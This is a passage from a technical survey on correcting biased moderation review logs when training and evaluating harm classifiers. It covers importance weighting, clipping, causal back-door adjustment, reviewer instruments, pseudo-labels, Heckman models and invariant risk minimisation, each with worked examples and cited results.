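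Even with the correct weights, the estimate from a single log can be wrong, because a real log can't contain 0.09 of a harmful post. About 91% of the time, none of the 90 ordinary posts is harmful, and the estimated recall is 1,000 / 1,800, or 56%. About 8% of the time, exactly one is harmful. That post counts as 1,000, and the estimate falls to 1,000 / 2,800, or 36%. The company will usually see a figure that is slightly too high and occasionally one that is far too low. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates consistently understated a classifier's error. This can happen when rare posts have large weights, because most samples miss them.

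A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give roughly the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for this log is 100,000² / 90,162,222, or about 111, although reviewers labelled 2,290 posts. The 90 reviewed ordinary posts account for almost all of the denominator. Reviewing another 270 ordinary posts would lower the weight of each to 250 and raise the effective sample size to about 441. Reviewing the remaining 200 posts with listed insults would have almost no effect.

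The measure is a rough guide because it doesn't account for the labels or the quantity being estimated. A random sample of 111 posts would contain about two harmful ones, far too few to estimate recall, but the log contains 940. The precision of the insult-only classifier depends only on posts with a listed insult. These posts all have the same weight, so the estimate of 50% is still based on 1,800 labels.

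### When user reports chose the posts

In the version of the example where user reports determined which posts with the coded phrase were reviewed, 240 of the 400 reviewed posts are harmful. The review rate is still 5%, so each reviewed post still gets a weight of 20. Weighting gives an estimate of 240 × 20 = 4,800 harmful posts with the phrase, but the true number is 800.

Weighting lowers the estimated recall of the insult-only classifier from 79% (900 / 1,140) to about 17%. The true recall is 53%, so weighting increases the error from 26 to about 36 percentage points.

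The weights fail because reviewers saw 30% of the harmful posts with the phrase but only 2.2% of the harmless ones. The correct weights are therefore 3.33 for a harmful post and 45 for a harmless one. To calculate these, the company would have to know that 10% of posts with the phrase are harmful, which is what it wanted to find out.

One way around this is to assume what unbiased data would look like. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) assumed that toxicity would be equally common whichever groups a comment mentioned. In their set of Wikipedia comments, 57.4% of those containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% overall, and they treated the gap as a product of selection. A comment's weight is the overall rate of its label divided by the rate of that label among comments with the same identity terms. If "gay" were the only term considered,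 toxic comments containing it would get a weight of 0.096 / 0.574, or 0.17, and non-toxic ones 0.904 / 0.426, or 2.1. The actual weights also took comment length into account.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. On the largest, with 1.8 million news comments, the false positive rate on sentences made from templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, and the differences in that rate between groups almost disappeared. AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, fell from 0.928 to 0.922 on the original test data. If comments about some groups really do attract more abuse on a platform, the distribution the method assumes differs from the one in which the classifier will be used. The weights then serve a fairness goal but may make the classifier's scores less accurate on real traffic.

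A simple check can detect some problems with the weights. The inverse propensities of all reviewed posts should add up to roughly the number of posts on the platform. In the example with two rounds of retraining, reviewers saw only posts with a listed insult or the coded phrase. The inverse propensities then add up to about 9,000 instead of 100,000, so the check detects the missing overlap. For a classifier that flags both kinds of post, weighting the log would still give a recall of 100%, although the true recall is 69%. When posts are reviewed because they were reported, the total is exactly 100,000, so the check passes even though the estimate is wrong.

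### Clipping and normalising

Clipping caps the weights so that no single post can dominate the estimate. The table shows the insult-only classifier's recall as estimated from the original log under different caps. In the last column, 1% of ordinary posts are harmful instead of 0.1%, which lowers the true recall to 37%. That column uses expected counts.

| Largest weight allowed | Effective sample size | Recall if no reviewed ordinary post is harmful | Recall if one is harmful | Recall if 1% of ordinary posts are harmful |
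|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 111 | 56% | 36% | 37% |
| 100 | 340 | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| 20 | 702 | 56% | 55% | 55% |
| All weights equal | 2,290 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

With weights clipped at 100, one harmful ordinary post changes the estimate by only three points. Clipping also biases the estimate, because each reviewed ordinary post now represents 100 posts instead of 1,000. This bias is small in the original example, where ordinary posts contain only 5% of the harm. If they contained a third of it, as in the last column, the estimate would be 16 points too high. Clipping is therefore safest when the company has good reason to believe that ordinary posts contain little of the harm, but it has the fewest labels for checking this.

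Other methods reduce large weights gradually. Kimura and Hino describe raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the full correction and 0 removes it. Taking square roots (λ = 0.5) raises the effective sample size in the example to about 427, but the estimated recall becomes 84% because posts with the coded phrase lose weight relative to posts with listed insults. Relative weighting instead replaces the denominator Pₛ(x) with a mixture of Pₛ(x) and Pₜ(x). If the target's share of the mixture is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

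Normalising means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of posts on the platform. Suppose by chance reviewers see 100 ordinary posts instead of 90 and find them all harmless. Each still has a weight of 1,000, so the weighted number of harmless posts is 108,200. Dividing by the platform's 100,000 posts would give an estimate of 108% harmless. The weights add up to 110,000, so normalising gives 98.4%, close to the true 98.1%. Normalised estimates have a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. Recall needs no separate correction because it is already a ratio of two weighted counts.

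### Why a neural network may ignore the weights

In training, an example's weight sets how much an error on that example adds to the loss. When a model is too simple to fit every example, the weights influence which errors remain. A large network may fit every training example, and then there may be no errors left to trade off.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested reweighting on networks that classified small photographs as cats or dogs. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Early in training, the networks favoured the class with the larger weight. The effect then faded, and for most ratios the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. It also faded when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the networks could memorise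 the wrong labels too.

The type of loss helps to explain this. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a correctly classified example with a large margin m has a loss of about e^(−m). Multiplying by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This matters a lot when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 500. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins.

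Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed the theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, training moves its boundary towards the one with the largest possible margin, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there. Convergence can be very slow. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. If the data can't be separated, for instance because identical posts have different labels, the weights also affect the final boundary.

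*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for very wide networks trained with a different loss, squared error. The result also covers methods that change the weights during training, for example by increasing the weights of examples the model gets wrong.

These results describe long training, and there are several ways to preserve the effect of the weights:

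- **Stopping early.** BERT normally needs three or four epochs of fine-tuning. Byrd and Lipton found that it took more than 100 for the effect of extreme weights to settle. A harm classifier with a normal training schedule may therefore still respond to them.
- **L2 regularisation.** This penalises large parameters and so limits how far the margins can grow. It partly restored the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues show that in their setting the penalty must be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.
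- **A different loss.** Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, used a loss that falls like 1/m for large margins. A weight then acts as a multiplier on the margin's scale, which larger margins can't wash out. On two image datasets, this gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. Early stopping also improved the results with cross-entropy.
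- **Subsampling.** Removing examples from over-represented groups changes the data themselves, and it did affect Byrd and Lipton's final networks. But to match the platform's mix, the review log would have to shrink to 90 ordinary posts, eight with the coded phrase and two with a listed insult.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four types of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weighting, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40 but needed 183 steps to distinguish the rare ones. With weighting, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. The same pattern appears in their simplified mathematical model, where both methods eventually reach the same solution. Weighting can therefore help a classifier learn a rare type of harm sooner, which is useful if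 training stops before an unweighted model would have caught up.

A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), supports the main finding. Vo repeated the cat and dog experiment with ratios up to 128:1, and the effect of weighting disappeared by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation restored some of it when the classes were equally common, but not when one was much rarer. Vo also tested covariate shift by changing the proportions of cats to dogs and cars to trucks in a task of classifying images as animals or vehicles. All the networks had a validation accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing, so this test provides almost no evidence on whether weights help under covariate shift, the most relevant case here.

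### Results on toxic comments

Moderate weights have helped on Civil Comments. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT for up to seven epochs and compared simple ways of balancing either the two classes or groups defined by both toxicity and mentions of identity.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
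| Ordinary training (ERM) | 61.3% |
| Classes weighted equally | 67.5% |
| Classes subsampled to equal size | 51.2% |
| Groups weighted equally | 72.0% |
| Groups subsampled to equal size | 71.8% |

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, shows a similar improvement. Weighting the classes equally raised worst-group accuracy on its version of Civil Comments from 56.0% to 69.2%.

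These gains are consistent with the effect fading in longer experiments, because Idrissi and colleagues stopped training at the best point. They used validation data with group labels to choose that point and settings such as the learning rate. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across their four datasets fell by an average of 17 points for group weighting and 10 points for group subsampling. A company that doesn't know which comments mention which groups may therefore gain much less.

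The weights were also far smaller than those for the review log. Idrissi and colleagues divide the comments into four groups by toxicity and whether they mention any listed identity, and the largest group is about 12 times the size of the smallest. In the log, the largest weight is 900 times the smallest. The studies aimed to treat groups equally rather than to match the mix of content on a real platform. They therefore show that weights can change a toxicity classifier, but not that weighting corrects a biased log.

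### When to weight training and when to weight only evaluation

A company that knows its propensities and has overlap should weight its evaluation. The classifier is fixed by then, so the identity applies however large the network is. Pinterest, for example, uses a weighted estimator to measure harmful content. A company that weights its evaluation should publish the effective sample size and the number of labels that carry the largest weights alongside the result. It should also use weighted validation data to choose the threshold and decide when to stop training, since using unweighted data from the log would favour a classifier that does well on listed insults.

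If selection depended only on X, training often needs no weights, because a flexible model can learn the right rates from the unweighted log. When the model can represent the true relation, weights add variance without removing bias, and Wang and colleagues cite Shimodaira's result that ordinary training is then the better choice with large samples.

Weights are more useful for a model that can't fit every kind of post, such as a linear activation probe trained on many examples. They are also more useful when only the last layer of a network is retrained. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this setting and cites findings that weights have less effect on larger models. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) chooses a weight for each example and reports leading worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments. It also suggests that training the whole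 network on weighted data may not always be necessary.

It is best to test different strengths of weighting. A developer can train one model without weights, one with clipped weights and one with full weights, then compare them on weighted validation data. With an effective sample size of 111, small differences between the models will mostly be noise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single strength ignores the uncertainty about which is best, and proposes averaging models instead.

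Pure label shift has an easier remedy than retraining. If the model's scores match real frequencies in the training data, the developer can convert each score to odds and multiply by the ratio of the new odds of harm to the old. When prevalence falls from 10% to 2.2%, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17. This correction leaves the network unchanged, so it works even if reweighting the examples would have had no effect on the trained network.

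If users' reports or other hidden information determined which examples reviewers saw, weights based on content alone are unreliable for both training and evaluation. The company then needs a random sample or other information about how the selection worked.

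## Can causal adjustment correct for confounding and hidden selection?

Causal adjustment can keep a classifier's accuracy steadier when the link between a recorded confounder and harm changes, but it somewhat reduces accuracy when the link stays the same. Hidden selection is harder to correct because the data lack the information that determined which posts got a label. Each correction method relies on an assumption that ordinary moderation practice can easily break. The experiments behind these conclusions used tweets, film reviews, political speeches, hospital notes, public hate speech datasets, loan records and calls to a child-welfare hotline, but no platform moderation logs.

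### The back-door formula

Suppose a company trains a classifier on posts from a forum and a news site. Posts containing a certain word are harmful 60% of the time on the forum and 20% of the time on the news site, and 90% of the training posts with the word come from the forum. A classifier that sees only the text learns the average:

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56

If z is the site, this is the sum of P(y | x, z) P(z | x). The back-door formula, from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, replaces P(z | x), the site's share of posts with the word, with P(z), its share of all posts:

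P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The notation do(x) means putting the word into a post rather than finding it there. If each site supplied half of the training posts, the adjusted estimate is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 40%. The adjustment keeps the estimate from rising just because the word is common on a hostile site.

The table compares the two estimates after the mix of posts changes. Harm rates on each site stay the same.

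| Share of posts with the word that come from the forum | True harm rate | Error of the plain estimate (56%) | Error of the adjusted estimate (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 90%, as in training | 56% | 0 points | 16 points |
| 50% | 40% | 16 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 24% | 32 points | 16 points |

If the mix reverses, the adjusted estimate is closer to the truth than the plain one but still much too high. Its error is at most 20 points, compared with up to 36 for the plain estimate. Adjustment therefore makes the estimate more stable, but the plain estimate is still more accurate when more than 70% of the posts with the word come from the forum.

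A company that knows where each new post comes from should use 60% for the forum and 20% for the news site. Adjustment is for confounders that the company knows during training but not afterwards. For example, it may have surveyed the authors of its training posts about their age.

The formula also requires that z not be an effect of the content in the causal graph, which rules out the number of user reports. In addition, z must block every path between content and label that has an arrow pointing into the content. If a quarrel influences both what people write and whether it is harmful, adjusting for the site alone leaves the path through the quarrel open.

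### Fitting the formula in a text classifier

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, apply the formula to logistic regression. They represent each text by the words it contains and add one feature for each of the two values of a confounder z. The feature for the text's actual value is set to a number v, and the other to 0. After training, the classifier scores each new text once for each value of z and averages the two probabilities, weighting each by that value's share of the training data.

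Two extra features can matter among thousands of words because the L2 penalty discourages large weights. If z predicts the label well, the model can use the z features instead of spreading the same information over many words. Raising v from 1 to 10 strengthens this effect, because the z features can then make the same contribution to the score with a hundredth of the penalty.

Landeiro and Culotta examined the weights in a classifier that predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, adjustment moved the weights of gender-related words close to zero but reduced the weights of location-related words only slightly.

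Their experiments also changed how common each label is within each group, which the two-site example held fixed. The formula's old P(y | x, z) is then out of date, but the average can still be stable. Suppose 75% of forum posts and 25% of news posts in the training data are harmful, and the words in one post double the odds of harm on either site. The post has an 86% chance of being harmful if it comes from the forum and 40% if it comes from the news site, so with equal site shares its adjusted score is 63%. If the two sites' harm rates swapped, these probabilities would swap too, and the average would still be 63%. If the post came from the forum, a plain classifier that recognised the forum's slang would still score it near 86%, although the correct probability would now be 40%.

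### Tests with a changing link between label and source

For the Twitter experiment, Landeiro and Culotta resampled 6,000 users so that the link between gender and city varied from strongly positive to strongly negative, separately in the training and test data. The overall shares of each gender and city stayed the same. In one setting, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When the link was the same in training and test data, the strong adjustment (v = 10) lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

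Discarding data until all four combinations of gender and city were equally common worked about as well on Twitter. But it did about ten points worse than the other methods on film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Few reviews were of horror films, so balancing the groups left little training data.

In a third experiment, the confounder and label were inseparable in the older training data. The task was to identify Canadian politicians' parties from their speeches, and the confounder was whether their party was in government. Every Liberal in the older data was in government and every Conservative was in opposition, but the parties had swapped places by the time of the test data. When the training data included only five speakers from the new parliament, discarding most of the old data beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Adjustment did better than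 discarding once there were 58 such speakers. A moderation company would have the same problem if nearly all its harmful examples came from one site and nearly all its harmless ones from another.

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, added a test on data that changed naturally. They trained on late-2013 tweets by members of the US Congress and predicted the members' party from tweets posted up to August 2016, with healthcare as the confounding topic. Classifiers with adjustment were more accurate on average, and their accuracy varied less over time. They also found cases of over-adjustment, in which controlling for a variable reduced accuracy.

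Two studies from 2023 apply the method to data from several institutions. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tests it on detecting mentions of drug abuse in 4,405 clinical notes from two sources. The problem is similar to the one in harm data, although these are not harm data, because 41% of the notes from one source were positive and 20% from the other. The study trained classifiers on a similar imbalance and then varied it in the test data. Adjustment raised AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.06 when the source with few positives in training had many in the test data. It lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the original imbalance was even stronger in the test data, because recognising the source was then more useful for classification.

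The other study, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, repeated this with clinical notes and hate speech. For hate speech, it combined 41,144 texts written by people to challenge classifiers, 46% of them hateful, with 10,703 sentences from a white supremacist forum, about 11% of them hateful. The researchers again created the shifts by resampling. They measured the slope of AUPRC as the ratio between the two sources' rates of hate moved away from its training value. A slope of zero means that AUPRC did not depend on this ratio. The table shows the slopes when 36% of all texts were hateful.

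| Representation of the text | Slope without adjustment | Slope with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | −0.044 | −0.001 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.039 | −0.011 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.038 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Without adjustment, the language models' representations were barely more stable than a list of words, and the larger Llama model was no better than the smaller one. Adjustment removed nearly all of the slope for the list of words but only about half for the largest model. The word-based classifier was then the most stable, but it still had lower AUPRC. The researchers trained only a logistic regression on top of each language model, so the results don't show how well adjustment works when a company fine-tunes the whole model, as many harm classifiers require.

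### Predicting a confounder that nobody recorded

Companies often have not recorded the confounder, even for their training posts. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) trains a separate classifier to predict the confounder and then adjusts for the predictions.

Errors in those predictions can undo most of the adjustment. Suppose the company in the first example doesn't know which site its posts came from, and a site classifier mislabels 20% of the posts from each site. Of 1,000 training posts with the word, 900 come from the forum and 100 from the news site. The classifier labels 260 of them as news posts, but 180 of these are from the forum. The harm rate is then 48% among posts labeled as news, instead of 20%, and 59% among posts labeled as forum. With equal site shares, the adjusted estimate is 53%, only about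 a sixth of the way from the unadjusted 56% to the 40% that correct site labels would give.

One remedy is to keep only the training examples for which the confounder classifier is confident. This discards a lot of data, about half of it at a confidence threshold of 90%. Landeiro and Culotta had more success with correlation matching. If r′ is the correlation between the label and the predicted confounder, they estimate the true correlation as

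r = r′ × √(1 + Vₑ / V_z)

Here Vₑ is the variance of the prediction errors and V_z is the variance of the true confounder. The method then goes through the predictions and changes one whenever doing so brings the observed correlation closer to r, until the correlation stops improving. The table shows the standard deviation of the city classifier's F1 across different shifts, so lower values mean a more stable classifier.

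| F1 of the gender classifier | Predictions used as they are | Confident predictions only | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

Matching worked about as well with the best gender classifier as with users' recorded gender, but with the worst classifier it made the results less stable than no correction did. The formula also assumes that prediction errors are unrelated to the label. A dialect classifier that tends to mistake angry posts for dialect would violate this assumption, and matching could then move the correlation in the wrong direction.

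### Differences between reviewers as an instrument

None of this helps when posts are selected for labeling by user reports made for reasons that nobody recorded and no classifier can predict from the text. One option is to use an instrument, which is something that changes a post's chance of getting a label but has no other connection with harm. Chen, Li and Mao use differences in the decisions people make about similar cases.

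Suppose two triage workers decide which posts go to a separate labelling team. Each receives 4,000 randomly assigned posts with a coded phrase, of which 400 are harmful. The strict worker sends on 400 posts, of which 200 are harmful. The generous worker sends on 800, of which 240 are harmful. The log therefore contains 1,200 posts, and 37% of them (440) are harmful, although the true rate is 10%.

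Let R be the worker, and as before let S be 1 if a post gets a label. The estimate is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(SY, R | X) / Cov(S, R | X)

When two workers receive equal numbers of posts, this is the number of extra harmful posts the generous worker sends on divided by the total number of extra posts that worker sends on, which is (240 − 200) / (800 − 400), or 10%.

The answer is right only because the generous worker's extra posts were as harmful as the average post with the phrase. This would happen if both workers reacted to hidden warning signs the same way and the generous one had a fixed extra chance of sending on any post. But a generous worker may well send on the next most suspicious posts. If 120 of the 400 extra posts were harmful, the estimate would be 30%.

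Without this assumption, random assignment still gives a range for the harm rate. In the second case, the generous worker found 320 harmful posts among 4,000, so the rate is at least 8%. The 3,200 posts this worker did not send on could all be harmful, so the rate is at most 88%. A third worker who sent on 3,600 of 4,000 similar posts and found 380 harmful ones would narrow the range to between 9.5% and 19.5%. Chen, Li and Mao also train a classifier to minimise the worst-case error within such ranges. With two classes, the classifier flags a kind of post if the midpoint of the range for that kind is above 50%.

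The experiments tested both versions on 10,459 loan applications with known outcomes, using ten simulated loan officers and hiding the outcomes of the applications these officers rejected. The range-based classifier beat one trained only on the visible outcomes, and its advantage grew as hidden information influenced the decisions more. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as ignoring selection. The range-based classifier also beat the exact method when the exact method's assumption held, perhaps because the ratio of covariances is hard to estimate.

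Moderation can break the more basic assumptions too. If a company sends the worst reports to its most experienced staff, who reviews a post is linked to how harmful it is. Moderation labels are also judgements, unlike loan repayment, which is a fact. If the same person decides whether to examine a post and whether it breaks the rules, a stricter person changes which labels posts receive as well as how many posts are labelled.

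### Filling gaps with expert agreement

Other methods use the cases on which people agree. In their 2018 study of a child-maltreatment hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a model to predict whether call workers would investigate a referral. If the predicted chance was below 5%, they treated the referral as a true negative and added it to the training data. They could then use weights to correct for the remaining selection. On the real data, the method did not change how well the classifier ranked cases, because there were few referrals that workers almost always dismissed. It helped on the partly artificial data, which were built so that the workers' confident dismissals were correct.

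High predicted agreement among experts can be misleading if one expert handled all the cases of a certain type. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates how the prediction would change if each expert's past decisions counted slightly more. The method infers agreement only if the prediction doesn't depend heavily on one or a few experts. The classifier learns from the experts' decisions in those cases and from observed outcomes in the others. On the hotline data, this improved precision for high-risk cases that the observed outcome, removal of the child from home, didn't capture.

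The method assumes that experts who agree are right, and the data can't test this. Reviewers who don't know a new coded insult may dismiss every report about it. The method would then fill the gap in the labels by adding all those posts to the training data as harmless, and the classifier would be confidently wrong about them. The method also doesn't address selection by hidden information, because if that information leads reviewers to make different decisions about posts that look the same, there is no agreement to use.

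### Pseudo-labels from expectation-maximisation

A pseudo-label is a model's own estimate, used in place of a missing label. Chang and Wiens generate these with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating missing values and refitting the model. Their method is for logs that record every unlabelled item as negative.

The method first trains a classifier on the labelled items and a second model to predict t, each item's chance of getting a label. It then repeats two steps. In the first, items with a real label keep it, and each other item gets the classifier's current probability as its pseudo-label q. In the second, the classifier is refitted to minimise

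ℓ(p, q) + q × ℓ(p × t, ỹ)

Here p is the new predicted probability of harm and ỹ is the label in the log. The first term keeps predictions close to the pseudo-labels. The second lowers the predictions for unlabelled items, especially those that were likely to be labelled. Considered on its own, an unlabelled item with a pseudo-label of 0.5 would move to about 0.35 in one round if it had a 90% chance of being labelled, but only to 0.49 if it had a 5% chance. Lowering these predictions is meant to offset the higher scores that such logs give to frequently tested groups.

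In one simulation, a quarter of people had labels. The table shows AUC across several versions of the simulated relationship between features and outcome.

| Training method | Median AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 0.787 | 0.768 |
| Labelled people only | 0.815 | 0.623 |

Ignoring unlabelled people worked better in a typical case, while pseudo-labels avoided the worst failures. Counting everyone without a label as negative gave a median of only 0.657. On hospital sepsis data with simulated testing decisions, pseudo-labels reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the true labels.

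The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled items with the same recorded features are equally likely to be positive. User reports break this assumption. In the earlier example, 60% of the reported posts with a coded phrase were harmful, so the unreported ones would get pseudo-labels of about 0.6, although only about 7% of them were harmful. The second term would barely lower these pseudo-labels in each round, because each post had only a 5% chance of review.

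### Modelling review and harm together

The economist James Heckman developed a different approach to hidden selection in the 1970s. Heckman-type models have one equation for selection and another for the outcome, and they allow the unrecorded causes of the two to be correlated. For moderation, the equations could be:

- A post gets a review if a · x + b · r + u > 0.
- A post is harmful if c · x + e > 0.

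Here x is the content, r is something that affects only review, and a, b and c are weights to estimate. The terms u and e stand for everything unrecorded. The usual version assumes they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, posts that are unexpectedly likely to get a review are also unexpectedly likely to be harmful.

The model fits both equations together by choosing the values that make the whole log most probable. Unreviewed posts also help estimate the selection equation. But very different answers can fit a log from a single level of review. All three rows of the table match the example in which reviewers saw 5% of the posts with the coded phrase and 60% of the posts they saw were harmful. The last column shows what each row predicts if reviewers have more time and see 20% of the posts with the phrase.

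| True harm rate | Correlation ρ | Harmful share when 5% get a review | Harmful share when 20% get a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 0.37 | 60% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 60% | 35% |

Changes in review capacity can therefore reveal the true rate. If the harmful share falls to 35% when reviewers see 20% of posts, the model's estimate of the true rate is 10%. Without a variable such as r, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

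A company that brings in extra reviewers during a crisis breaks the first assumption, because harm is likely to rise along with capacity. The model could then attribute a real increase in harm to weaker selection and overestimate the usual harm rate. Organised reporting can break the assumption about shape. If the targets of abuse report harmful posts while a political group reports its opponents' harmless ones, a single correlation can't describe both kinds of report. Varying review capacity at random would solve the first problem but not the second.

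## Does training for the same behaviour across several sources help?

Training a classifier to behave consistently across several data sources can make it rely less on shortcuts. In tests on harmful content, however, the gains have mostly been modest, and labels from the setting where the classifier will be used have helped more.

Training for the same behaviour across sources needs less information than causal adjustment, because a company only has to know which source each example came from, such as a site or a month, and doesn't have to identify the confounder. Researchers call these sources environments. If the word "immigrants" predicts harm strongly on a hostile forum but weakly on a news site, while threats predict it equally well on both, threats are probably the more reliable sign on a third site.

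### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2019 and called it invariant risk minimisation, or IRM. It splits the classifier into two parts. Φ turns a post into features, and w turns the features into a score. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, IRM has two levels:

- Choose Φ to minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), the total loss over the training environments.
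- Allow only features for which one and the same w gives the lowest possible loss in every environment separately.

Mentions of immigrants break the second rule. The best weight on them is large for the forum and small for the news site, so no single w is best for both. Removing the mentions from the features resolves the conflict.

This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large model, because every candidate Φ requires a new search for the best w in each environment. The practical version fixes w at 1, so that Φ produces the score itself, and minimises

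Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether scaling every score up or down slightly would reduce the loss in that environment. If the slope is zero in every environment, the same scores suit all of them. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a classifier sees only whether a comment mentions a certain identity. In one environment, 80% of comments with a mention are toxic and 20% of the others are. In another, the figures are 90% and 10%. Ordinary training produces predictions of 85% and 15%. These are too extreme for the first environment and not extreme enough for the second, so the slopes are about +0.09 and −0.09, and each squared slope is about 0.0075. Using the mention cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.42, so dropping it is worthwhile only if λ is above roughly 36.

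If the figures had been 85% and 15% in both environments, both slopes would have been zero and IRM would have kept the shortcut. IRM can detect an unreliable feature only if the feature's link with the label varies between training environments, so a mistake that reviewers make equally often on every site looks as stable as a real sign of harm.

### Toxic comments with a reversed correlation

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* tested IRM on Civil Comments. It used two training environments and one test environment for each of four identities. Half of the comments in each environment were toxic, and half were about the identity.

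The environments differed in their label-switching probability, the share of comments that break the rule "toxic if about the identity, otherwise not". It was 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment. A classifier that used only the identity would therefore be right 80% and 90% of the time in training but 10% in the test. The researchers trained logistic regressions on numerical representations of the comments, using either ordinary training (ERM) or IRM.

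| Identity | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, reversed correlation | IRM, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiversity | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 5 to 10 points for three identities and made no real difference for neurodiversity. It also lowered accuracy in the training environments by 3 to 6 points. Even 58.1% is a weak result, since guessing would be right half the time. The researchers estimated that a classifier unaffected by the correlation could reach about 80%, the accuracy of a similar model on comments that mentioned no identity. For comments about Black identity, IRM closed less than a third of the gap between ERM's accuracy and that 80%.

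The gain was more noticeable in how evenly errors were spread between comments about an identity and other comments. One measure averages the gaps between these two groups in false positive rate and miss rate. For Black identity, IRM reduced this average from 50 to 30 points.

The result for neurodiversity may have differed because the identity is harder to recognise in a comment's text. When the classifiers had an explicit indicator of the identity, ERM's accuracy on neurodiversity under the reversed correlation fell from 63.0% to 47.0%, while IRM's fell only to 56.8%, giving IRM an advantage of about 10 points there too. IRM seems to help most when ordinary training can easily pick up the shortcut.

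These results are also somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best partly by its accuracy in the test environment. A company that doesn't know how its next site will differ can't do this.

The researchers then looked for the feature that IRM had used instead of identity. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but the sum is usually larger for a longer comment. IRM's accuracy under the reversed correlation was 62.3% with sums and 50.0% with averages. The researchers concluded that IRM was probably relying on comment length.

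This test doesn't completely isolate length, because averaging also makes all the numbers smaller, which may have made the words harder for the model to use. ERM's accuracy fell too, from 56.5% to 12.0%, close to what the identity alone would give. If IRM relied on length, it had learned a feature that was stable across its environments but doesn't make a comment toxic. Length would predict toxicity poorly on a platform that limits posts to a few sentences.

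### Too few environments

Two training environments were enough to expose one deliberately varied correlation, but real platforms differ in many ways at once. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out what IRM needs in that case.

In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Others, called environmental features, have averages that differ between environments. If there are more training environments than environmental features, IRM with unlimited data and a linear model finds the best classifier that doesn't use environmental features. Otherwise, a classifier that uses them satisfies IRM's rule and has a lower training loss, so IRM selects it.

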